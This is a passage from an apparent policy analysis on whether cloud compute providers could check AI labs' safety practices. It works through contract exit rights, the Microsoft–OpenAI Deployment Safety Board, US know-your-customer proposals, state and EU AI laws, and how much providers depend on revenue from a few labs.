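In May 2026, a compute provider publicly claimed a right to take compute back on safety grounds. On 6 May, SpaceXAI, the SpaceX AI business that builds the competing Grok models, announced in *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic would use Colossus 1, a cluster with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Bloomberg noted at the time, in *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026), that the companies gave no price, length or exit terms.

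Musk then said that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Taken at face value, this would let an outsider with a stated concern for the public cut off a lab's compute, which is the kind of right that the worry about self-provisioning assumes. It would also be an extraordinary term for a lab to accept, because a competitor could count almost any accident as harm to humanity, and Musk did not explain who would decide.

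The terms published since do not support him. Two weeks later, SpaceX published a prospectus for its share sale. Willison (2026) reproduces its passage on the deal, in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and a second site, Colossus II. Either company may end the agreements for any reason on 90 days' notice. The passage contains no condition about harm, and either company would need one only to end the agreements sooner.

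#### "The short term was our request"

On 28 May Musk gave a different reason for wanting the compute back. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal* reports his warning that SpaceX might withdraw if its own capacity became "super tight". SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term.

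SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, stated the exit terms more precisely. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* quotes the new wording, under which either party could give 90 days' notice after an initial three months. SpaceX could therefore have had the machines back after about 180 days, by early November 2026. Musk's post, read literally, promised Anthropic 180 days before the notice period began. The filing is more reliable than the post because SpaceX's lawyers had to answer for it.

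The lawyers were also answering SEC staff, who had asked whether SpaceX should make the agreements public. A company generally has to file a contract on which its business is "substantially dependent". *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes SpaceX's reply that it did not depend on the deal. SpaceX said that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. It added that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences".

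That reply implies that a cutoff would cost SpaceX little. The claim deserves some scepticism, because SpaceX was seeking permission to keep the agreements private, and a low cost of ending them helped its case. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports how large the relationship had become by October. The argument also meant that SpaceX did not file the agreements, so outsiders cannot check whether they contain a harm clause.

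Musk may have been describing an ordinary acceptable use term in dramatic language. He may also have meant the 90-day exit, which SpaceX could use over a safety concern as freely as over a shortage of chips. The unpublished text could contain a separate clause on harm, but that would fit poorly with his later account, in which he cited only the length of the lease and the notice period to explain why SpaceX was free to take back the compute.

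#### The October terms

Anthropic's filing of 26 October showed that the companies had enlarged the deal and postponed the earliest date either could leave it. Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. After that, either can cancel each agreement on 90 days' notice, according to the filing as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. An amended filing of 10 November gave the same spending ceiling, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) ("Musk responds to reports that Anthropic may not renew its SpaceX lease").

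The later dates matter in an emergency. Suppose one of Anthropic's models caused a serious accident in mid-December 2026 and SpaceX wanted to stop hosting the company. Under the exit clause alone, SpaceX would have to wait until January to give notice on the first agreement and keep supplying those machines until at least April. It could not withdraw the rest before the end of May. An order from a court or regulator might work sooner, as might a harm clause, if there is one.

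Anthropic can also leave on the same notice if it finds better machines elsewhere or dislikes a demand. If the chip shortage ends, the clause will favour Anthropic.

SpaceX could still use the clause to make demands. In February 2027, for instance, it could offer to leave the first agreement in place if Anthropic let outside experts test its next model. Nothing in the public parts of the lease forbids this. But SpaceX could also use the threat of ending the agreement to seek a higher price or access to Anthropic's technology. The known effects of the negotiations so far are a larger order from Anthropic and a longer guaranteed stay.

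### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board with members from both companies. The companies have described its task as approving either company's decisions to deploy models above a certain level of capability, such as GPT-4.

On that description, the board could hold up a product launch at OpenAI or Microsoft, not just advise on it, because a launch would need the board's agreement. This power is much narrower than control over compute. The board's task begins at deployment, so OpenAI could train a dangerous model and use it internally without a decision from the board. No published term ties the supply of chips to the board's approval, either. If OpenAI ignored a refusal, Microsoft would have to look for a remedy elsewhere in its contract.

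The best-known test of the arrangement involved a breach by Microsoft. In June 2024 the New York Times reported that, according to the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing with an early form of GPT-4 in India in 2022, before the safety board had approved it. He said the board learned of the tests but did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that some had included an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

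The case for renting as a check depends on the provider being the cautious party. In India the provider was in a hurry to improve a product that competed with Google's search engine, and it ran the Bing tests without a review it had agreed to. Heim and colleagues had warned about financial ties that give both sides a reason to move faster, and the tests are an example. They also show a limit of any joint board, since its members are split evenly between the company that wants to launch and a company that profits if it does.

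The board may have privately asked for changes before it approved a product, or discouraged staff from proposing a risky one. But there is no public case in which Microsoft used the board to stop or delay an OpenAI release, or threatened to withhold compute to enforce the board's decision.

### Which rights protect whom

The rights in these contracts serve different interests. A commercial right protects the provider's income or competitive position. A legal-risk right protects it from lawsuits and lets it obey the authorities. A safety right would let it require a test or stop a model because of the danger to other people.

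| Right | Kind | Known use against a lab |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave may stop service over unpaid bills | Commercial | None |
| OpenAI must warn CoreWeave if it may be unable to pay | Commercial | None |
| Cloud investors receive exclusivity and spending commitments | Commercial | Yes, to direct the labs' spending and sales |
| Cloud investors are consulted, hold board seats or see a lab's data | Mainly commercial | None on safety |
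| SpaceX may end Anthropic's leases on 90 days' notice, from 2027 | Commercial, though it needs no reason | None |
| CoreWeave may suspend service to obey a legal order | Legal risk | None |
| CoreWeave may end Meta's contract over acceptable use | Legal risk | None |
| OpenAI must cover claims against CoreWeave over unlawful use | Legal risk | None |
| SpaceX may reclaim compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity | Safety, if the right exists | None |
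| Microsoft and OpenAI must jointly approve major deployments | Safety | Reviews, but no known refusal; Microsoft bypassed it |

"None" in the last column means no public instance. A quiet warning about an acceptable-use breach would not appear in a filing, and most of these contracts bind both sides to secrecy. Still, only the commercial rights have visibly affected what a lab did. A lab that has promised to spend billions of dollars with one cloud company has to buy its compute there, even if the provider never threatens it.

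A provider could use a contract right for a purpose other than its stated one. SpaceX's exit clause is commercial in origin, but it would be a stronger tool for a safety demand than the Deployment Safety Board, because SpaceX could remove the chips. However, SpaceX has not committed to using the clause that way.

A provider's legal-risk rights can change when the law does, even if the contract stays the same. If Meta used CoreWeave's machines in violation of a new statute on safety testing, CoreWeave would have grounds to end Meta's contract. Under the same statute, CoreWeave could suspend OpenAI's chips only if a court or regulator ordered it to.

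## What US law asked providers to check, and about whom

CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's machines when a court or regulator makes a binding demand, so a government's leverage under that contract depends on what the law lets it demand. The US government came closest to making cloud companies police AI training in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which makes businesses verify who their customers are and keep or report the records, as banks must. The proposal was aimed at foreign customers, so it would have required almost nothing of a company that rented machines to OpenAI or Anthropic. Commerce never finalized it.

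### From hackers to AI models

Foreign hackers were renting servers from US companies, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. In response, on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed an order telling Commerce to make IaaS providers verify their foreign customers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 13984* (2021), cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as its main legal basis. That act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Commerce asked for public comments that September and received 21, but did not propose a rule for more than two years.

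In October 2023 President Biden signed a broad order on AI, Executive Order 14110. It required Commerce to make the same providers report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that might help with cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to foreign resellers of US computing.

On 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, combined the two orders in one draft regulation, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft has three main parts.

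Under the customer identification programme, each provider would write its own procedures for identifying its customers. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect the customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, along with the names of any "beneficial owners", the individuals who own at least 25% of the customer or exercise substantial control over it. The provider would verify these identities and keep the records for two years after the account closed or fell out of use. The Commerce Department could exempt a provider from these checks if it had a good programme against abuse, but the provider would still have to file the AI reports.

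Under Commerce's draft rule, a provider would have 15 days to report a foreign person's large training run. The report would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the customer protected its model weights and list any breach of them in the previous four years. A provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts, because the draft counts that as knowledge. Commerce left the technical definition of a reportable model for later. *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, noted that the wording could capture every sufficiently large model.

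Under the proposed rule, the Secretary of Commerce could bar providers from serving a foreign person with a pattern of using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or set conditions on that person's account. The Secretary could do the same to customers in a country where a significant number of people did this. The proposal named no such country (Cleary Gottlieb, *Proposed Rulemaking by U.S. Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, 2024).

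This last power would have worked slowly. Commerce would first have had to consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments, among others. According to the explanatory text, a decision would have taken effect 30 days after publication, but the draft regulation itself gave providers 180 days before they had to act. A cluster of 60,000 H100 chips could finish two training runs of 10²⁶ operations in those 180 days.

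### A Chinese lab and a US lab on the same machines

Suppose a US cloud company in Virginia has such a cluster to rent out. Two labs apply to use it for 90 days, each to train a model that meets Commerce's technical definition. One is based in Beijing, and the other is a San Francisco lab whose owners all live in the United States.

| What the draft rule provides | Beijing lab | San Francisco lab |
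|---|---|---|
| Provider asks who the customer and its owners are | Yes | Yes, to establish that they are US persons |
| Provider verifies identities and keeps records for two years | Yes | No, beyond reasonable care in checking the claim to be a US person |
| Provider reports the training run to Commerce | Yes, within 15 days | No |
| Commerce may have the customer barred | Yes, over malicious cyber activity | No |

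The Beijing lab could start training at once, because the report on it would not need Commerce's approval. Commerce could ask the provider follow-up questions during training. It would need evidence of malicious cyber activity to have the lab barred, and a failure to test the model for dangerous abilities would not be enough. The lab could also rent from a foreign subsidiary of the same cloud company, since the draft did not treat foreign subsidiaries as US providers.

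Once the provider was satisfied about the San Francisco lab and its owners, the rule would no longer apply. Even if the lab told the provider that it planned to train a model using 10²⁶ operations and release it untested, the provider would not have to report it.

The draft used location as well as nationality to decide who was foreign. It counted anyone in the United States as a US person, so a French founder living in California would not make the San Francisco lab foreign. If she moved back to Paris and kept 30% of the shares, she would become a foreign beneficial owner, and the provider would have to verify her identity even though the lab's safety practices had not changed. The main test for reporting training runs was whether the lab was training on a foreign person's behalf, but the provider might still have to report the lab's runs because the reporting form had an entry for a customer's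 foreign beneficial owner.

Commerce's examples show that the draft came close to covering deals between US cloud providers and US labs. In one, a US company invests in a foreign lab, partly in credits for its own computers, and has reason to believe the lab will use them to train a large model. The company would have to report the deal. Amazon's investment in Anthropic was similar, but Anthropic is a US company.

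The draft rule applied only to businesses that offer computing to customers, so it would not have covered a US lab training in its own data centre. A US lab that rented computing would also have been exempt. The rule would have given the government no information about US labs that rented, so the government would have lost none if those labs had switched to their own data centres.

### The rule's status in late 2026

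Industry opposed the draft rule. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that it could undermine foreign customers' trust in US cloud companies and that the government had not shown clear evidence it would work. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports a related objection that honest AI developers would move to non-US providers to avoid the checks. Akin Gump still expected Commerce to issue a final rule.

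Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but Order 13984, which he had issued himself, remained in force. His March 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) continues the emergency behind Order 13984, lists it among the orders issued under that emergency, and notes that Order 14110 was revoked. Commerce therefore still has presidential instructions to set up identity checks and a power to bar foreign customers. It no longer has the instruction behind the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers, and would probably need a new order or a different statute to revive them.

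Commerce shows little sign of finishing even the surviving part. In 2025, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed it as proposed and not enacted. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three main tasks for the bureau, on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg listed the pending, completed and withdrawn trade-related rules in the department's 2026 agenda, and the cloud proposal is not among them. That list might not cover a rule about cloud customers, so the absence proves little by itself. Together, the documents suggest that Commerce has left the rule dormant without formally abandoning it.

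### Renting what China cannot buy

Since 2025, US policy on cloud customers has focused on a gap in export controls. The controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company may be able to rent the same chips in another country and use them over the internet.

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to narrow this gap with the AI diffusion rule. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the rule sorted countries into three tiers for licensing exports of advanced chips and some model weights, and was meant to restrict China's use of offshore data centres. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule.

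Commerce then left the rule on the books for more than a year. After a decision by the GAO, Congress's audit office, the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the rule remained legally in force even though Commerce had stopped enforcing it. Miller & Chevalier found that the rule had still not been formally rescinded at the end of June 2026, with a replacement planned by September. In the meantime, the regulations still listed duties for cloud companies that Commerce had promised not to enforce.

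*Throwing Away the Toaster*, a 2025 article in the National Law Review, argued that formal rescission would leave no US export control on renting out raw computing. But according to Kharon, a research company that tracks sanctions and trade risks, Commerce's May 2025 guidance means that a provider may need a licence to train models for a company headquartered in China if the provider knows the work is linked to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This duty depends on what the provider knows about the use, which makes it closer to a safety rule than a check on names, but it covers only a few uses by certain foreign customers.

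Congress considered a broader fix, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control remote use of a restricted chip much as it controls the chip's export. The House passed it in January 2026, but the gap was evidently still open in June, when two House members introduced a Cloud Security Act. One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, complained that China could get around the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy", according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). That bill would allow providers to report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to Commerce, whereas the 2024 draft would have required reports of large training runs even when nothing seemed suspicious.

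By 18 November 2026, Commerce had issued a regulation restricting China's remote access to advanced compute. Kurland (2026) led a discussion of it in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*. It is the strongest of the remote-access measures because it is a regulation and the administration that wrote it presumably means to enforce it. It is directed at China's access, so it gives outsiders no obvious leverage over how a US lab tests or releases a model. The government can also apply export controls directly to a US lab, as it did in a letter concerning Anthropic in June 2026.

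### Proposals that reached US labs

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would cover customers based on how much computing they use. The government would set a threshold high enough to exclude ordinary cloud customers, and revise it as technology changed. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records on them and report high-risk cases. The San Francisco lab would be covered because of the size of its training run. Egan and Heim wanted to tighten export controls and also to give the government early warning of sudden advances in AI, and a scheme limited to foreigners would miss the labs most likely to make those advances.

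California's legislature passed a version of this idea in August 2024. The bill, SB 1047, mainly concerned developers, but section 22604 placed duties on anyone operating a "computing cluster". It defined this as a set of machines with fast connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100 chips at their eight-bit rated speed. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have to follow written procedures to:

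- obtain the customer's identity, means of payment, contact details and business purpose;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, which at first meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million;
- repeat the checks before each further use on that scale;
- keep the IP addresses and times from which the customer logged in;
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
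- be able to shut down promptly all the resources that the customer was using to train or run models.

The federal draft would have required a Virginia provider to check that its San Francisco tenant was American. SB 1047 would have required an operator subject to California law to ask the same tenant what it was training, and to be able to shut off the tenant's compute.

The section did not say when the operator should use the switch. The Attorney General could sue over violations of the bill and seek an injunction, and a judge might then have ordered a shutdown. The operator did not have to check whether its customer had tested a model properly. The bill required the developer to write a safety protocol, test the model, hire an outside auditor and build its own shutdown capability.

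SB 1047 is the only measure here under which a lab would have removed a check by moving into its own data centre, because the bill's customer checks applied only to operators with customers. The lab would still have had to be able to shut its models down, but no independent company would have kept separate records or been able to shut the models down as well.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected to its overall design because it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. He did not object separately to the cluster section.

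### Why lawmakers turned to developers

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which does not require cloud companies to check their customers. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that exceed its threshold of 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. All developers above the threshold must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report such dangers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

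New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

The EU AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer, which the Act calls a "provider", must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the European market. Advocates of renting hoped a cloud company might exercise this kind of power over releases, but the Commission has it regardless of who owns the chips.

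Even Order 14110 went directly to developers within the United States. Under a different statute, the Defense Production Act, it required companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Owners of very large clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power, but not what their tenants were doing. The Biden administration turned to cloud companies for information about foreign developers because those developers might not respond to its questions, whereas it could question US labs such as OpenAI directly.

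There were several practical reasons to place duties on developers rather than cloud providers. A lab has its own test results, which its cloud provider normally cannot see. Duties on developers also cover labs that split their work among several clouds, as well as Google DeepMind and Meta, which train largely on their own companies' machines. A rule for providers would have to deal with each of those cases separately.

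Politics also mattered in California, where Newsom convened a group of experts after vetoing SB 1047. Their June 2025 report emphasised transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, built SB 53 around those recommendations. Dropping the cluster section also removed likely opposition from cloud companies, though it is hard to tell how much that mattered. The EU's choice owes more to its law's origins in product safety, where the company that puts a product on the market is responsible for it.

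This choice leaves regulators heavily dependent on what labs report about themselves. Heim and colleagues proposed cloud companies as independent witnesses because of this problem. SB 53 instead relies on employees to expose false reports. An employee can know much more about a skipped safety test than a cloud company's billing department, but has to be willing to risk their career to report it.

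### Could the foreign-customer rule have grown?

A defender of the 2024 proposal could reply that its limits were temporary. Once cloud companies had trained staff, built databases and learned to recognise large training runs, extending the checks to US labs would have cost little. The draft already required providers to ask every new customer enough to tell Americans from foreigners. Each provider would also have sent Commerce an annual certificate describing the tools it used to detect large training runs, and those tools would work the same way for any customer. According to the draft's summary, commenters in 2021 generally supported verifying every prospective customer's identity.

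Banking law is one precedent. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 first required records and reports of certain transactions, such as large cash payments. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress also made banks verify the identity of anyone opening an account. SB 1047 is a closer precedent. Its list of payment details, including the virtual currency wallet, follows the federal list almost word for word, but the bill applied it to customers of any nationality, based on the amount of compute involved.

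Commerce could not have made that change so easily. IEEPA covers dealings in which a foreign country or person has an interest, and the emergency behind Order 13984 concerns cyberattacks from abroad. Neither covers a US lab renting from a US company to train a model for US customers. Commerce would have needed another legal basis, perhaps the Defense Production Act to require reports, and almost certainly a new statute to gain the power to cut off a US lab. Banks' duties grew because Congress passed new laws, including the 2001 law it passed weeks after the September 11 attacks.

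Even under a widened version of the draft, Commerce would have learned only that the San Francisco lab was training a model with 10²⁶ operations and when it expected to finish. To make the lab postpone a release for safety, Commerce would also have needed a safety standard, evidence that the lab had failed to meet it, and authority to order a cutoff for that reason, with a delay much shorter than 180 days.

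## How much providers depend on revenue from a few labs

US law never obliged cloud companies to police American labs, so a cutoff on safety grounds would have to be the provider's own choice, which depends on what the provider would lose. SpaceX earned over a third of its revenue from one customer, reportedly Anthropic, in the third quarter of 2026, and CoreWeave earned 30% from its largest. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily replace Anthropic, although people often infer from such figures that providers are too dependent on the labs to stand up to them.

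### Revenue, backlog and firm commitments

A lab's share of a provider's revenue is the amount the lab paid over a quarter or a year, divided by the provider's total revenue for that period. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that supplies at least 10% of its revenue, but the company may identify the customer by a letter instead of a name. Sean (2026), in *Customer Concentration, Explained*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from these letters. CoreWeave's "Customer A" supplied 67% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 24% a year later, but CoreWeave notes that the letter may now refer to a different company.

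Backlog is revenue that a company has under contract but has not yet earned. A lab's share of it shows how much of the provider's expected growth depends on that lab. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that this share is harder to find than the lab's share of current revenue, because the accounting rule requires only a single total for backlog. The two shares can differ widely. A lab that supplies 5% of a provider's revenue today might account for half of the provider's backlog, so a cutoff would do the provider little harm this quarter but a great deal over the next five years.

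Backlog also combines firm commitments with ones that can be cancelled. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) describes firm commitments to Google and Amazon that include a "true-up". If Anthropic promises to spend $10 billion but uses only $7 billion of computing, it still pays the other $3 billion. The $120.5 billion that Anthropic may pay SpaceX is a maximum, and either company can end the leases at 90 days' notice from early 2027. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it would pay roughly $12 billion to $19 billion for the period from December 2026, depending on how the rent is divided between the two leases.

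A firm commitment protects the provider if the lab leaves, but not if the provider stops supplying compute. Anthropic can cancel its Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to cure it. Cutting Anthropic off without a contractual right to do so would probably be such a breach and would free Anthropic from whatever remained of its $110 billion commitment, so the commitment makes a cutoff more expensive for Amazon.

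### Why a large backlog may bring in little money

A provider starts earning most of its contracted revenue only when it delivers working machines. Nscale, a specialist provider, had $103.4 billion of contracts at the end of August 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors, but only $2.6 billion of that was active. Its 2025 revenue was $33 million. SB Energy, a SoftBank company building data centres for OpenAI, reports a backlog of about $439 billion and expects to earn about $1 billion of it within 24 months.

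Long contracts have the same effect even when the machines exist. Amazon's $110 billion from Anthropic covers ten years, an average of $11 billion a year. Late delivery can also reduce the total, because Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were running late.

A provider with a large backlog may therefore have very little leverage. Nscale has agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $44.6 billion of computing, but it cannot switch off machines it has not installed. It probably also needs the Anthropic contract to persuade investors to pay for them.

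### The largest customers

Microsoft reported total revenue of $92.3 billion for the quarter to September 2026 in its earnings release, *FY27 Q1*. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, citing Microsoft's quarterly filing, that $10 billion of this came from OpenAI. The table compares this with the latest figures for five other providers.

| Provider | Largest identifiable AI customer | Share of revenue or backlog | Date | Source |
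|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 11% of revenue | Quarter to 30 September 2026 | Bishop, from Microsoft's filing |
| Oracle | Probably OpenAI | No share published; total backlog is $664 billion | 31 August 2026 | Cape Fear Advisors, from Oracle's filing |
| Amazon | Anthropic | About 19% of the cloud division's $578 billion backlog | 30 September 2026 | Sean, from both companies' figures |
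| Google | Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion of commitments; share not stated | 2 November 2026 | Sean, from Anthropic's filing |
| CoreWeave | Unnamed "Customer B" | 30% of revenue | Quarter to 30 September 2026 | Sean, from CoreWeave's filing |
| SpaceX | "Customer B", reportedly Anthropic | 34.5% of revenue | Quarter to 30 September 2026 | Cape Fear Advisors, from SpaceX's filing |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Amazon also supplies OpenAI and does not publish OpenAI's share, so Anthropic may not be its largest AI customer. The 19% is also slightly too high, because Anthropic's minimum covers spending from May 2026 and Anthropic had already paid some of that by September. Oracle's backlog is nearly ten times its revenue for the last financial year. If one lab accounts for much of that backlog, Oracle's current revenue greatly understates how much its future depends on that lab.

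The choice of denominator matters most for Microsoft. OpenAI supplies about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports an analysis that puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. Microsoft could survive the loss of OpenAI, but its AI business would lose most of its sales, and the managers of that business would presumably have a say in any decision to cut OpenAI off.

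SpaceX's dependence on one customer is growing quickly. Customer B supplied 19.5% of its revenue in the second quarter and 34.5%, or about $5 billion, in the third. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported that Customer B is Anthropic, and the amounts fit Anthropic's lease. By December, when Anthropic expects to have all the capacity it is leasing, the rent will be about $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. SpaceX's revenue from all other customers was $9.5 billion in the third quarter. If that amount stayed the same, Anthropic would supply 49% of SpaceX's revenue.

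Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, attributes more than half of SpaceX's income to those two tenants. 杨 (2026), in *SpaceX最大单一客户曝光，Anthropic每月付款逾30亿美元，Q3营收占比超1/3* ("SpaceX's largest single customer revealed"), reports that only two customers passed 10% of revenue in the third quarter. One was Anthropic, and the other, at 16.6%, may be several government agencies counted together. If so, Google supplied less than 10% and the two tenants together less than 44.5%, so Udinmwen's figure cannot have been true that quarter. It becomes plausible in a quarter that includes the full Anthropic rent.

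### What Anthropic has promised, and to whom

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counts at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases in the October prospectus. At least $389.9 billion of that goes to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Anthropic must pay much of it even if its own sales disappoint. Early November's amended filing gives firm minimums for the three large clouds, which can be set beside the ceilings for two other suppliers:

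- Google: at least $121.3 billion, from April 2026 to July 2033. Anthropic expects to buy a further $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031.
- Amazon: at least $110 billion, from May 2026 to April 2036.
- Microsoft: at least $44.9 billion, from November 2026 to June 2033.
- SpaceX: up to $120.5 billion, into 2029, with the early exit described above.
- Nscale: up to $44.6 billion.

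Anthropic has also committed to lease chips and data centres. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total of all purchase and lease obligations in the 10 November amendment at $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and about half of the total by the end of 2030.

No supplier dominates this list, which limits how much any one of them can demand. But they all depend on Anthropic's money. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion, and it spent 58% of that on computing and infrastructure. Its obligations for the coming year are slightly larger than a full year of revenue at that pace. It held nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could pay for now. Its customers have committed to far less. Kahn puts Anthropic's backlog at about $10.8 billion in June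 2026, and many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

A cutoff by one provider could therefore hurt the others. If SpaceX withdrew its machines and Anthropic had to turn customers away, Anthropic would have less money to pay Google and Amazon. Those two companies might win some of the business Anthropic had given SpaceX, but they would also have reason to worry about their own contracts with Anthropic.

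### What a cutoff would cost the provider

The simplest estimate multiplies the monthly rent by the time it takes to find another tenant. At $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX would lose:

- $6.2 billion if it took two months to re-let the capacity;
- $18.6 billion if it took six months, which is more than SpaceX's entire revenue in the third quarter.

These are illustrations, not forecasts. They assume that SpaceX supplies all the capacity, that the machines stand empty and that the next tenant pays the same rent. A fuller estimate allows for a different rent:

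loss = *R* × *t* + (*R* − *N*) × (*T* − *t*)

Here *R* is the old monthly rent, *N* the new one, *t* the number of months the machines are unrented and *T* the number of months the old tenant would have stayed. Suppose Anthropic would have stayed for another 30 months and SpaceX needs two months to replace it. If the new tenant pays 20% less, SpaceX loses $6.2 billion while the machines are unrented and another $17.4 billion over the following 28 months. If the new tenant pays 10% more, SpaceX earns an extra $8.7 billion over those 28 months, which leaves it $2.5 billion better off after the initial loss.

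The result also depends on how long the tenant would have stayed. If Anthropic already planned to leave in three months, cutting it off could cost SpaceX at most three months' rent, or $9.3 billion, however long the machines then sat idle. So a provider has less to lose from cutting off a tenant with a short, cancellable lease than one with a firm ten-year commitment.

Losing a large customer would hurt CoreWeave more than Microsoft. OpenAI brings Microsoft about $3.3 billion a month, a little more than Anthropic will pay SpaceX. Losing that revenue for six months would cost Microsoft $20 billion, less than half of its $45.9 billion operating profit in the September quarter. CoreWeave's largest customer pays it about $366 million a month. Losing that customer for six months would cost CoreWeave $2.2 billion, equal to 60% of its revenue for the quarter.

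All of these estimates leave out the cost of any lawsuit, savings on electricity and any use the provider makes of the chips itself.

### Could SpaceX easily replace Anthropic?

*K* depends on what the provider cannot replace, whereas the argument that dependence makes providers timid is based on share of revenue. A provider that gets half its revenue from one lab would lose no rent if an equally good customer replaced that lab the next morning. SpaceX relied on this point in its June letter to the SEC.

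Microsoft's late deliveries support the claim because they show a company with plenty of money was still waiting for chips in October. Musk was also relaxed about the price. According to Stocktwits, he said the lease might end, or might continue at a lower, equal or higher rent.

Some of SpaceX's later conduct is harder to reconcile with the lawyers' letter. The rent at full capacity is now about two and a half times what it was when they wrote it. Few companies can take on a lease of that size, so SpaceX might have to divide the machines among many smaller tenants, which takes longer. In October, SpaceX also agreed to postpone the earliest date either side could give notice. If Anthropic were easy to replace, SpaceX would gain less from keeping it longer, although Anthropic may have asked for the extension.

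SpaceX would quickly put the chips to use if it ran Grok on them, but no outside customer would be paying for them. Udinmwen reports that Musk has warned that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI. If so, SpaceX would give up a lot of profit by taking the machines back, even if none of them stood idle.

SpaceX's argument is strongest for a provider with standard chips that many customers are waiting to rent. It weakens as the tenant gets larger or the shortage eases, and it is weaker still for a provider that designed a site around one lab's needs. The letter was probably a fair description of a $1.25 billion lease in June 2026, but it gives less reassurance about a $3.1 billion lease and very little about a glut.

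### Debt makes the waiting time matter

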